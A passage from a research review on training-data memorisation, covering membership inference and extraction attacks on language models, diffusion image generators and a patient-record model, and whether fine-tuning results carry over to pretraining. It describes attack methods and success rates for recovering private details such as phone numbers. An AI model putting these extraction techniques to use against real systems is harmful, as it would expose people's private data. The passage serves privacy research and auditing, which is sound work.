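That conclusion holds for the loss threshold but not for every attack. The law predicts a score of almost exactly 0.5 for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but LiRA reached an AUC of 0.678 at that ratio. The law's score and AUC are different measures, although guessing gives 0.5 on both. A model can therefore hold detectable information about its training texts well beyond the ratio at which raw loss stops revealing it.

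### Weak attacks or weak memorisation

Weak attacks explain part of the failure. The cleanest evidence is the mid-training experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which an ideal reference model raised the AUC by 0.2 with the target model and documents unchanged. LiRA's AUC also rose when Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues gave it more reference models, from 0.594 when four of them had trained on the text to 0.678 when 64 had.

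But the gains then levelled off, and a further doubling of the number of reference models added almost nothing. If imprecise estimates had been the only problem, more reference models should have kept helping. A more likely explanation is that training once on a typical text changes its loss by less than the loss varies between training runs. The Hubble results fit this explanation, because the same low-compute attacks are nearly useless on text that appears once in the training data but nearly perfect on text that appears 64 times. Weak memorisation is probably the larger part of the reason that attacks fail on text a model has seen once.

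Better attacks may still be possible, because LiRA reduces each model's response to a single number and an attacker who holds the weights could measure much more. Nobody has run LiRA on a model of current size, since that would require pretraining many reference models of that size. Larger models memorise more, but larger datasets dilute each text, so results from small models could overstate or understate how well the attack works on current ones.

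A near-random average is also weak evidence about the most strongly memorised texts. An attack that ranked 1% of members above every non-member, and guessed at random on the rest, would have an AUC of only 0.505. The near-random results on the Pile are therefore compatible with complete memorisation of a few famous books.

### Membership and extraction

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found no correlation, in their 140-million-parameter model, between how easily a text could be identified as a member and how easily it could be extracted. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability of the next 50. None of the members was extractable in practice.

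The model is small and saw little repeated text, so it may have had almost nothing to extract. A larger model could show some connection. But the two measures can also differ more generally, because a membership attack depends on how much training changed the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. If training raises the probability of a 50-token passage from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁵, comparison with a good reference model could reveal the change, but the passage would still be far too unlikely for anyone to obtain by sampling.

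A famous quotation may be easy to extract even when LiRA cannot determine whether a particular document containing it was in the training data. Whether a membership test succeeds or fails is not evidence of whether the model can reproduce the text.

### Testing whole datasets

Finding out whether a developer used a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive, does not require a reliable answer for each article. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) proposes pooling the evidence across the collection. It describes a hypothetical dispute in which a writer suspects a developer of training on their books, and a trusted third party gets access to the model's probabilities and runs the test.

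Pooling can turn a very weak signal into a strong one. Suppose that an attack has an AUC of 0.55 and that its scores follow bell curves of equal width. The average member then scores about 0.18 standard deviations higher than the average non-member. With n texts in each group, the expected difference between the two averages is 0.18 × √(n ÷ 2) standard errors:

| Texts in each group | Expected difference, in standard errors |
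|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 |

A difference of four standard errors would arise by chance about once in 30,000 tests, so an attack that is almost useless on one article can give convincing evidence when applied to a thousand. The attack needs even fewer texts when they come in well-matched pairs. Banaei and colleagues found that the included document gained more in about 85% of pairs. At that rate, 20 pairs would typically produce 17 such results, and chance would produce 17 or more only about once in 800 tries.

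Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined paragraph scores to test whole documents and datasets for membership. They reported success on both pretrained and fine-tuned models.

Pooling still needs some signal, as *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out. It cites a theoretical result that the accuracy of membership inference falls to the level of guessing as the training set grows. It also notes that the usual tests need the model's probabilities, which many products do not return, and proposes a version that works without them, except when the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples.

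*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses only the text that a model produces. The tester splits the disputed dataset in two, fine-tunes the model on one part and measures how much its output changes on the other. The change was significantly larger for datasets that the model had already trained on. The method requires the developer to let customers fine-tune the model, as some do.

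The hardest requirement is a fair comparison group. The owner of the disputed texts has to supply similar texts that the developer cannot have used. For a newspaper, the obvious choice would be articles published after the model's release. But these differ in date from the disputed articles, the same flaw that Das and colleagues found in the benchmarks, and pooling magnifies it. If newer articles are slightly harder to predict, so that date alone gives an AUC of 0.55, a test on 1,000 articles from each period would produce the same difference of four standard errors even if the model had trained on none of them.

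## Memorisation in image generators and medical-record models

Image generators also copy some of their training data. Most of the images researchers have recovered from large pretrained generators appeared many times in the training data. Small models trained for many epochs on a few hundred images copy much more often. There is less evidence on models of patient records, and it is harder to interpret because a model can often infer a diagnosis from the rest of a record.

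### How a diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and many other image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. At each training step, the program mixes a random amount of noise into an image, and the model has to predict that noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

loss = squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise

When a is near 1, the image is almost intact, and when a is 0 only noise remains. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a caption. Each run starts from different noise, so the same caption normally produces different images.

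Exact matching is no use for images, because saving a file in another format changes its pixels. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) measured the root-mean-square difference between pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a large image as a copy if the difference was at most 0.15. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. A generated portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but differed by more than 0.3 from every training image, so it did not count as a copy.

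### Images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues attacked an early version of Stable Diffusion, with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images:

1. They searched the training data for near-duplicates and chose the 350,000 images with the most copies.
2. They gave the model each image's caption 500 times, which produced 175 million images.
3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical, since different starting noise should have led to different results.
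4. They compared the flagged images with the training data.

The researchers found 94 copies by the pixel rule, and 109 when they included near-copies recognised by eye, or about one for every 3,200 captions. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the search had started from heavily duplicated images, so this alone does not show that unduplicated images are safe. The researchers therefore also tried to extract the 10,000 training images least like any others, and recovered none.

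Imagen, which has two billion parameters, copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. Comparing this rate with Stable Diffusion's exaggerates the difference, because the top 1,000 images are easier targets than the top 350,000. Unusual images give a better comparison. Imagen copied three of the 500 it was tested on, and none of the three had a duplicate in the training data. But Imagen trained for more steps than Stable Diffusion and on a smaller dataset, so it may have trained on each of these images many times.

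### What later work found

A caption describes its picture, so an image generated from the caption may resemble the original even if the model has memorised nothing. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measured this problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested whether each generated image resembled its source more than it resembled random images, and this test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images as memorised.

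They then made a matched comparison for 61 images that an earlier benchmark listed as memorised. They scored how closely the images generated from each caption resembled the source, and used 300 captions of other training images as controls. For 36 of the 61, the typical resemblance was unusually close, with at most 5% of such findings expected to be false positives. Using the closest generated image instead of the typical one raised the count to about 46. Only five of the 61 images were copied at the pixel level, and most of the other matches were in layout. Because the controls were also training images, the model may still have stored something about images that did not stand out in this test.

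Online shops often publish partial copies of an image, such as the same room with a different poster on the wall. Removing duplicates may miss these pictures, as it misses near-duplicates in text. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that these "template" copies persisted even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without captions or access to the training data.

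The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 report in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) that removing near-duplicates cut the number of likely copies by a factor of five. They measured this on small models trained for the purpose, not on Stable Diffusion 3 itself. Evidence on newer diffusion models is scarce. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found so few verified examples of memorisation in SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion, that it fine-tuned the model on 51 images to create some.

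#### Generators that predict tokens

Some newer generators convert an image into tokens and predict them much as a language model does. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, tested several trained on ImageNet. To extract an image, they gave the model the image's first few tokens and let it complete the rest, as in discoverable extraction.

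| Model | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| VAR, 310 million parameters | 3.05% | 0 |
| VAR, 2.1 billion parameters | 94.57% | 698 |
| RAR, largest version | 49.80% | 36 |
| MAR, largest version | 3.40% | 5 |

The best attack on comparable diffusion models identified 6.38% of members. MAR, which leaked the least of the three large models, uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens. Extracting the 698 images took only 5,000 attempts, and the method produced no copies of images outside the training data. These models were trained on a single labelled collection far smaller than a web dataset, so the figures may not hold for commercial products.

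### Membership tests on images

The strongest early membership results came from small models. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack, which identified 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack worked best at intermediate noise levels, because very low or very high noise makes denoising about equally difficult for members and non-members. Averaging the loss over several noise samples and over mirrored copies of the image raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

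Among about a million images generated by similar models, the researchers also found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the training set. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the set and retrained, they found copies of 986, so most of the copying did not depend on duplicates.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, argue that such experiments provide little evidence about pretrained generators. In the studies they reviewed, models were trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 to 4,096 epochs, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on hundreds of millions of images for one epoch. Other studies attacked Stable Diffusion but took their non-members from a different collection than the members. Liang and You correctly classified over 80% of each group from the content of the images alone. Das and colleagues found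 the same flaw in text benchmarks.

Liang and You found that the published attacks did much worse on models pretrained for one epoch, with similar members and non-members. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the standard attacks "completely failed" on pretrained Stable Diffusion. A newer attack rewords an image's caption and checks whether the model still produces something close to the original. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack did significantly better than existing ones on early versions of Stable Diffusion, with comparable members and non-members. But existing attacks do so poorly on pretrained models that beating them does not show that the new one could establish whether a particular artist's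 picture was in the training data.

### When copying begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed small diffusion models through training on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. For a model with four million parameters, they found that

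good images appear after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset

copying begins after about 300 × (number of training images) steps

With 1,000 training images, the model generates good new faces without copying for about 200,000 steps. With 10,000, this period lasts until about step 3 million. With fewer than about 330, the rule implies that copying starts before the model generates good images.

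The likely reason is that a model minimises its training loss by turning every noisy image back into a particular training image, but the function that does this is very irregular, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. A smooth approximation produces new faces, and the model fits the irregular details only after much more training.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger datasets, in proportion to their size, even when every model had used each of its images equally often. They trained on the whole dataset at every step to control for repetition, since a model normally uses each image less often in a given number of steps when the dataset is larger. The number of epochs is therefore not enough to predict copying, because a thousand epochs on a small dataset are riskier than a thousand on a large one.

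Majhi and Bagchi found a similar pattern in colour images from CIFAR-10. They trained each model for 100,000 steps, except where stated, and generated 500 images from it:

| Training images | Copies among the 500 | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, trained for 300,000 steps | 24 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

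A hospital that trains a generator on a few hundred scans should therefore expect copies if it trains for long. In the experiments on faces, the loss on unseen images began to rise before copying started, so the hospital can watch for that rise as a warning sign. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the same sign appeared during further training of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and that stopping at that point can prevent copying.

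The figure of 300 steps per image will not carry over to other models. The faces were grey and only 32 pixels across, the models had at most 16 million parameters, and most developers use a different training method. Wider models also started copying sooner. The rule describes a dataset as a whole, so a model could still copy an image early if it appears hundreds of times. Such repetition may explain why Stable Diffusion copied some pictures although it was probably far from copying typical ones.

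### Models of patient records

Patients with rare diagnoses are a particular concern, because the diagnosis can identify them even in a record without a name. Feldman's theory also predicts that an accurate model will memorise examples like theirs. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2. This model learned to predict the next entry in hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public collection with identifying details removed. Each record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests.

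In the main test, they gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and generated many continuations. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The AUC here measures how well the model separates patients with the diagnosis from those without it.

| Diagnosis | Share of patients who have it | AUC from age alone | AUC from 50 codes | Patients flagged from 50 codes | Share of flags that were right |
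|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

Prompts that gave only age led to no flags. Longer prompts revealed more, but much of this could be ordinary medical inference. For example, one patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Running the same test on comparable patients outside the training data would show how much the model can reveal by inference alone.

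The researchers worried more about another case, in which the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and soon left. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which they considered a failure because nothing in the prompt pointed to alcohol. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the prediction is only weak evidence that the model remembered this patient.

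To test whether the model was recalling a patient's record or inferring from general patterns, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the age in the prompt. If a small change made the prediction disappear, the model was probably relying on the individual record. In the two examples they present in detail, predictions were similar for patients of similar ages, which suggests the model was using general patterns. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, but general medical knowledge could also explain that.

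In another test, the prompt contained only a patient's age and the code for a diagnosis or procedure that appeared just once in the training data. Two of these codes led the model to predict a sensitive condition with high probability, but the codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, so the prompt had already revealed the sensitive information. In a sample of 10,000, the Min-K% membership test found no significant difference between records inside and outside the training data.

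The study therefore found no clear case of a memorised patient. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study covered one model and used a simple membership test that also fails on text that language models have partly memorised. An average over thousands of records could also hide a few patients whose details the model had stored.

### Where images and records differ from text

In both text and image models, duplicates in the training data make copying more likely, and membership tests work much better after many epochs of training than after one. Researchers can calculate how often a language model would produce a given passage, but with a diffusion model they usually have to generate images and count the copies, so they can easily miss a rare one.

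Some of the contrast may come from the type of model rather than the type of data. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same simple loss attack on token-predicting image generators and on diffusion models, and it did better than guessing only on the token-predicting ones.

The prompts also differ, because the opening of a passage is part of the text to be recovered, whereas a caption contains none of the image's pixels. Captions still matter, and Sharma and Martiniani cite earlier work that found copying common in models that use captions and much rarer in models that do not.

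Measurements of copying also depend more on how copying is defined when the outputs are images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had copied five of 61 pictures by one standard and 36 of the same 61 by another. In patient records, the harmful detail may be a single code, and without a comparison group researchers cannot tell from such a short match whether the model memorised the code or made a good guess.

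## Whether findings from fine-tuned models carry over to pretraining

Fine-tuned models usually reveal far more of their training data than pretrained ones, so attack success rates measured on fine-tuned models are poor estimates for pretraining. Repetition and small datasets increase memorisation at both stages. Attack rankings carry over only partly, because some of the best attacks on fine-tuned models rely on a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

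A claim that a finding "carries over" could mean any of three things:

1. The rates are the same. If an attack recovers a third of the phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, it would recover about a third of similar numbers in a pretraining dataset.
2. The causes are the same. Whatever increases memorisation in fine-tuning also increases it in pretraining.
3. The ranking of attacks is the same. The attack that works best on fine-tuned models also works best on pretrained ones.

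### An early study

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model for 20 epochs on three small datasets: 7,180 emails from the energy company Enron, 36,718 samples from Wikipedia and 42,068 from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They also planted 50 copies of a sentence containing a six-digit number, so a full run would train the model on that sentence 1,000 times.

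On Wikipedia, with the false-positive rate limited to 10%, a reference-model attack found 19.2% of members after full fine-tuning and 81.6% when only the final layer was trainable. The planted number was harder to recover. Reliable extraction needs an exposure of about 20, and the highest reported value is 14.5. The reported values come from versions of the model that balanced quality and privacy well, so a model at the end of training might have revealed more.

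The attack kept finding more members while the loss on unseen text was stable, so a developer watching only for overfitting would have missed the growing leak. A model that Mireshghallah and colleagues trained from scratch on the same Wikipedia samples leaked even more than the fine-tuned one. Many passes over a small dataset are therefore enough to make its contents easy to detect, even without starting from a pretrained model.

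### Extraction after fine-tuning

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 general Enron emails and 2,000 emails containing phone numbers. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. The researchers gave each model the text before a phone number and checked whether greedy decoding produced the right digits. Training lasted three epochs, so even an email with one copy went through the model three times:

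| Copies in the dataset | Times the model trained on the email | Numbers recovered, Llama 3.2 1B | Numbers recovered, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 12 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 15 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The researchers did not run the same test on the models before fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for about two decades, so both models may have learned some of the numbers in pretraining. A person's number may also appear in several emails. Testing before fine-tuning matters because, in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), larger models revealed more personal information even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The rise between one copy and five is better evidence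 of memorisation in fine-tuning, because earlier knowledge should affect all the groups about equally.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested a wider range of repetition. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, into 75,000 other training examples and trained four models for three epochs. The number of copies needed for extraction differed greatly between models. With five copies, 46.9% of the items could be extracted from Gemma 2 2B and 16.4% from Llama 3.2 1B. With ten copies, the figures rose to 88.1% and 64.4%. Almost nothing could be extracted from Gemma 3 1B with ten copies, but 61.7% could with 50.

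Each group contained different items, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 items at every level of repetition. The model revealed none of them with one copy of each, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50. This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the increase.

One of the four models was VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy. It revealed 45.8% of the items with 50 copies, so a privacy guarantee for pretraining does not protect data that a developer adds later. When the researchers fine-tuned with differential privacy instead, they extracted nothing from any of the four models. But the models became less accurate, and Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 79% to 47%.

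### No single rate to carry over

Both studies fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for three epochs with the same method. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered a third of the phone numbers that appeared once in the training text, but Noor and colleagues report little extraction at low repetition. The studies trained on different texts, and Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high and batches a sixteenth of the size. If the extraction rate can change this much between two fine-tuning runs, neither study's result is a safe estimate for pretraining.

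Rates for pretrained models are usually much lower. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave three open models the start of passages from their training data and counted how often they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They did so in 0.2% to 0.9% of attempts for passages that appeared once. For passages with ten or more copies, the rate was 2.8% for OLMo 3 and over 45% for the other two models, although the figures for those two come from 26 passages or fewer.

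Part of the gap arises because a phone number is a much shorter target than 50 tokens. The choice of test passages matters even more. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a pretrained model, on a public benchmark of passages that each appear only once in the Pile. It completed 50.8% of them, more than the share of single-copy phone numbers recovered from either fine-tuned model, but the benchmark's designers had deliberately chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. Comparing rates therefore means little unless researchers chose the texts the same way at both stages.

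### Membership attacks on fine-tuned models

An attack that Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski describe in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) looks only at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. A training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.95 when p is 0.05, but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. Training should therefore leave the clearest trace where the model predicts badly. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one:

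score = total rise in log-probability ÷ total fall in log-probability

The totals include only tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the rises add up to 0.9 and the falls to 0.3, the score is 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for three epochs on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 39.4% and 82.6% of members, depending on the dataset. A plain loss threshold found at most 5.5%.

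After one epoch of fine-tuning, a membership attack on a larger GPT-2 model had an AUC of 0.895 and found 54.1% of members. After three epochs it found 90.2%. Attacks do far worse on text used only once in pretraining, so the number of passes cannot explain the whole gap in attack success between fine-tuning and pretraining.

*JUMP* (2026) found a much weaker signal after one pass. It tested a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The attack's AUC was 0.526 after one epoch, 0.732 after two, and 0.902 for the version with the lowest loss in a run of up to four epochs. But after the first epoch, the loss on unseen text had fallen by only 0.002, compared with 0.1 for the lowest-loss version, so the model had learned very little of any kind. How much a model retains from one pass depends on the data, the learning rate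 and other settings.

### The effect of LoRA

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling factor and A and B are narrow matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A and B at a typical width of 16 contain about 131,000 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W.

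Ilić and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a set of news articles. The table gives the share of members their attack found at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

They conclude that the fine-tuning method affects privacy more than model size does. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of LoRA, because both methods used the same learning rate. LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may have learned less from the articles. The benefit also varied between datasets. On a different collection of news, the attack found 46.7% of members in a LoRA version of Llama 2, more than the 39.4% it found in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

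LoRA does not prevent extraction either, since both studies of phone numbers used it. Its matrices are large enough to store such details. In the version of Llama 3.2 1B that Al Sahili and colleagues trained, they contain about 11 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the lower estimate given earlier for a LoRA adapter, they could hold 22 million bits. Two thousand ten-digit phone numbers need about 66,000 bits, or 0.3% of that.

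Another option is to leave all the weights unchanged and train only a short sequence of numbers placed before each prompt. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that membership attacks on these prompt-based methods did poorly regardless of model size, whereas larger models memorised much more when training changed the weights.

### Why the rates differ

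Five differences between fine-tuning and pretraining could explain the gap, and researchers have varied several of them separately.

The most obvious factor is the number of passes over the training data. In *JUMP*, a second epoch raised the AUC by about 0.2 when the data and other settings were kept fixed. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* found that a second pass also helped attacks in pretraining. *EL-MIA* (2025), a study of attacks on names and other sensitive details, found that success rose with every epoch of fine-tuning. The effect of model size was less regular. A model with a billion parameters was the easiest to attack after one or two epochs, and larger models became easier to attack than it only in later epochs.

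Fine-tuning also gives each text a much larger share of the model's capacity. The 10,000 texts in the GPT-2 experiment contain 1.28 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 350 bits for each of them, although pretraining has already used some of that capacity. The comparable figure in the earlier calculation for a large pretrained model was about 0.002 bits. Ilić and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B for three epochs on increasing amounts of text:

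| Texts in the fine-tuning data | AUC, plain loss | AUC, loss compared with the pretrained model | AUC, their attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

Each fivefold increase in data lowered the attack's AUC by about 0.07. If this continued, the attack would do no better than chance once the data reached about 35 million texts, or 4.5 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of a large pretraining run. The decline may well slow before then, but its direction agrees with the evidence on dilution in pretraining.

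A third difference is that a fine-tuned model has usually seen its training text more recently. The whole GPT-2 experiment lasted under 4 million tokens. In the pretraining experiments by Zuo and colleagues, a small model's advantage on text it had already seen lasted for at least several hundred million tokens. An attacker therefore usually tests a fine-tuned model before it has had time to forget. None of the fine-tuning studies above varied timing alone, but the Hubble experiment did so in pretraining and found that texts seen later in training left a stronger trace.

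Fine-tuning data is also often narrower than pretraining data. Once a model has learned the style and vocabulary shared by a set of medical letters, most of what is left to learn is specific to individual letters. This could increase memorisation, but none of these experiments isolated the effect.

The last difference is in the attacker's tools. Anyone attacking a fine-tuned version of an open model can download the original, which has the same design and has usually not seen the private data. Ilić and colleagues kept the larger GPT-2 model fixed and changed only the reference:

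| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original pretrained model | 0.895 |
| The same model fine-tuned on unrelated text | 0.864 |
| A smaller pretrained model | 0.789 |
| A model of the same design with random weights | 0.591 |

The last row is the most relevant to pretraining. A model has only random weights before pretraining, so an attacker has no useful earlier version to compare it with to see what pretraining changed. A different pretrained model can serve as the reference, but it may have trained on the same web pages.

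These experiments show that the number of passes, dataset size and the choice of reference each matter, but not how much of the gap each one explains, because none changed a fine-tuning run step by step until it resembled pretraining. A direct test would use the same documents, with the same number of passes, in both the pretraining and fine-tuning of one model.

### Whether the ranking of attacks carries over

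Al Sahili and colleagues used the same scores on pretrained and fine-tuned models to judge whether a model's continuation correctly copied its training data. The last row shows their own method, which compares the probability of the continuation with and without the text before it.

| Score | AUC, pretrained GPT-Neo 1.3B | AUC, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | AUC, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
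| Probability of the continuation | 0.826 | 0.906 | 0.913 |
| Compression | 0.822 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Min-K% | 0.839 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.557 | 0.868 | 0.749 |
| With and without the preceding text | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.927 |

Min-K%++ did worst on all three models. The researchers' own method did best on GPT-Neo and Qwen but second worst on Llama. Plain probability scored close to the best throughout, so an attacker would lose little by using it on either pretraining or fine-tuning data. The tests also used different texts, with 50-token continuations for GPT-Neo and phone numbers for the other two models.

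Rankings of ordinary membership tests are less stable. Min-K%++ was generally the most effective attack on text inserted into Hubble's pretraining data, but in the main fine-tuning experiments by Ilić and colleagues, it did worse than plain loss in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Some attacks also depend on conditions that pretraining rarely provides. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's predictions of a text improve when similar examples are placed before it. The examples help little if the model has already learned the text thoroughly. The attack reached an AUC of 0.942 on a set of medical conversations. It is likely to do worse on pretrained models, because one pass over the training data leaves plenty of room for improvement on members as well as non-members.

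The best evidence that an attack can transfer comes from Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*. They fine-tuned ten models on each of three datasets, which gave them many texts whose membership they knew. They trained a small classifier to recognise members from the predictions of each model before and after fine-tuning. Its average AUC was 0.908 on seven similar models that were not used to train it, and its AUCs were higher, from 0.936 to 0.972, on three models with quite different designs.

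Classifiers trained on more varied examples did better on new combinations of model and dataset. A classifier trained on one model and one dataset had an AUC of 0.998 on other texts from the same combination but only 0.796 on new combinations. With the same number of examples spread over all 30 training combinations, the AUC on new combinations rose to 0.860.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves a similar trace in models of different designs, but weak evidence about pretraining, because every target model was fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 short texts. The classifier also relied most on differences between the fine-tuned model and the original. It did worse on Wikipedia text with two larger models, probably because they had already seen that text in pretraining and fine-tuning changed their predictions less.

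The ranking of planted texts carries over to pretraining better than the ranking of attacks does. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated in pretraining an experiment that Panda and others had run on fine-tuned models, and found the same ranking, with rare tokens first. Increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk for rare tokens.

### Detection and extraction

Noor and colleagues also tested whether membership scores predict which items an attacker can extract. They considered only items in the training data and measured how well each score separated the extracted items from the rest. Pooled across the models trained without differential privacy, the AUC was 0.691 for loss, 0.689 for exposure and 0.544 for a newer membership attack.

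Even these modest figures may overstate how well the scores perform, because the pool included items with one to 50 copies, and a score that merely detected repetition would do better than chance. In another set of fine-tuned models, the newer attack had distinguished members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 in several cases. It could therefore detect that an item had been in the data without indicating whether the model would reveal it.

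This result includes 3,613 successful extractions in 19,200 tests, so it is stronger evidence that detection and extraction differ than the earlier result from a small pretrained model, which had almost nothing to extract. To find out whether a model will reveal private details, a developer has to test extraction directly after both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### The inference, premise by premise

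The argument from a high rate in fine-tuning to a high rate in pretraining runs as follows:

1. An attack succeeds at a certain rate on a fine-tuned model.
2. It succeeds because the model memorised its fine-tuning data.
3. Models store examples by the same process in pretraining and fine-tuning.
4. Each text gets similar treatment at both stages, including the number of passes, the time between them and its share of the model's capacity.
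5. The attacker has equally good tools at both stages.
6. The attack would therefore succeed at about the same rate on a pretrained model.

The third premise is sound for ordinary language models, because pretraining and fine-tuning use the same loss and the same kind of update. Testing the second premise requires a control, which the phone-number experiment lacked.

The fourth premise is false for most pretraining text, and for that reason alone the conclusion about rates does not follow. The fifth is also false for any attack that needs the model from before training. For the same reasons, the poor performance of attacks on pretrained models is not evidence that fine-tuning on private records is safe.

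A conclusion about what causes memorisation can carry over from fine-tuning to pretraining even if the two stages treat each text differently, as long as a change such as adding copies has an effect in the same direction in both. Experiments at both stages support this shared direction for repetition and dataset size. The evidence on model size is less consistent, because the effect of size in fine-tuning depends on the method and the number of epochs.

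The fifth premise matters most for ranking attacks. Attacks that use only the model's own probabilities can at least be run on a pretrained model, but attacks that measure the change from an earlier version lose most of their advantage when no earlier version is available.

### Where pretraining comes closest to fine-tuning

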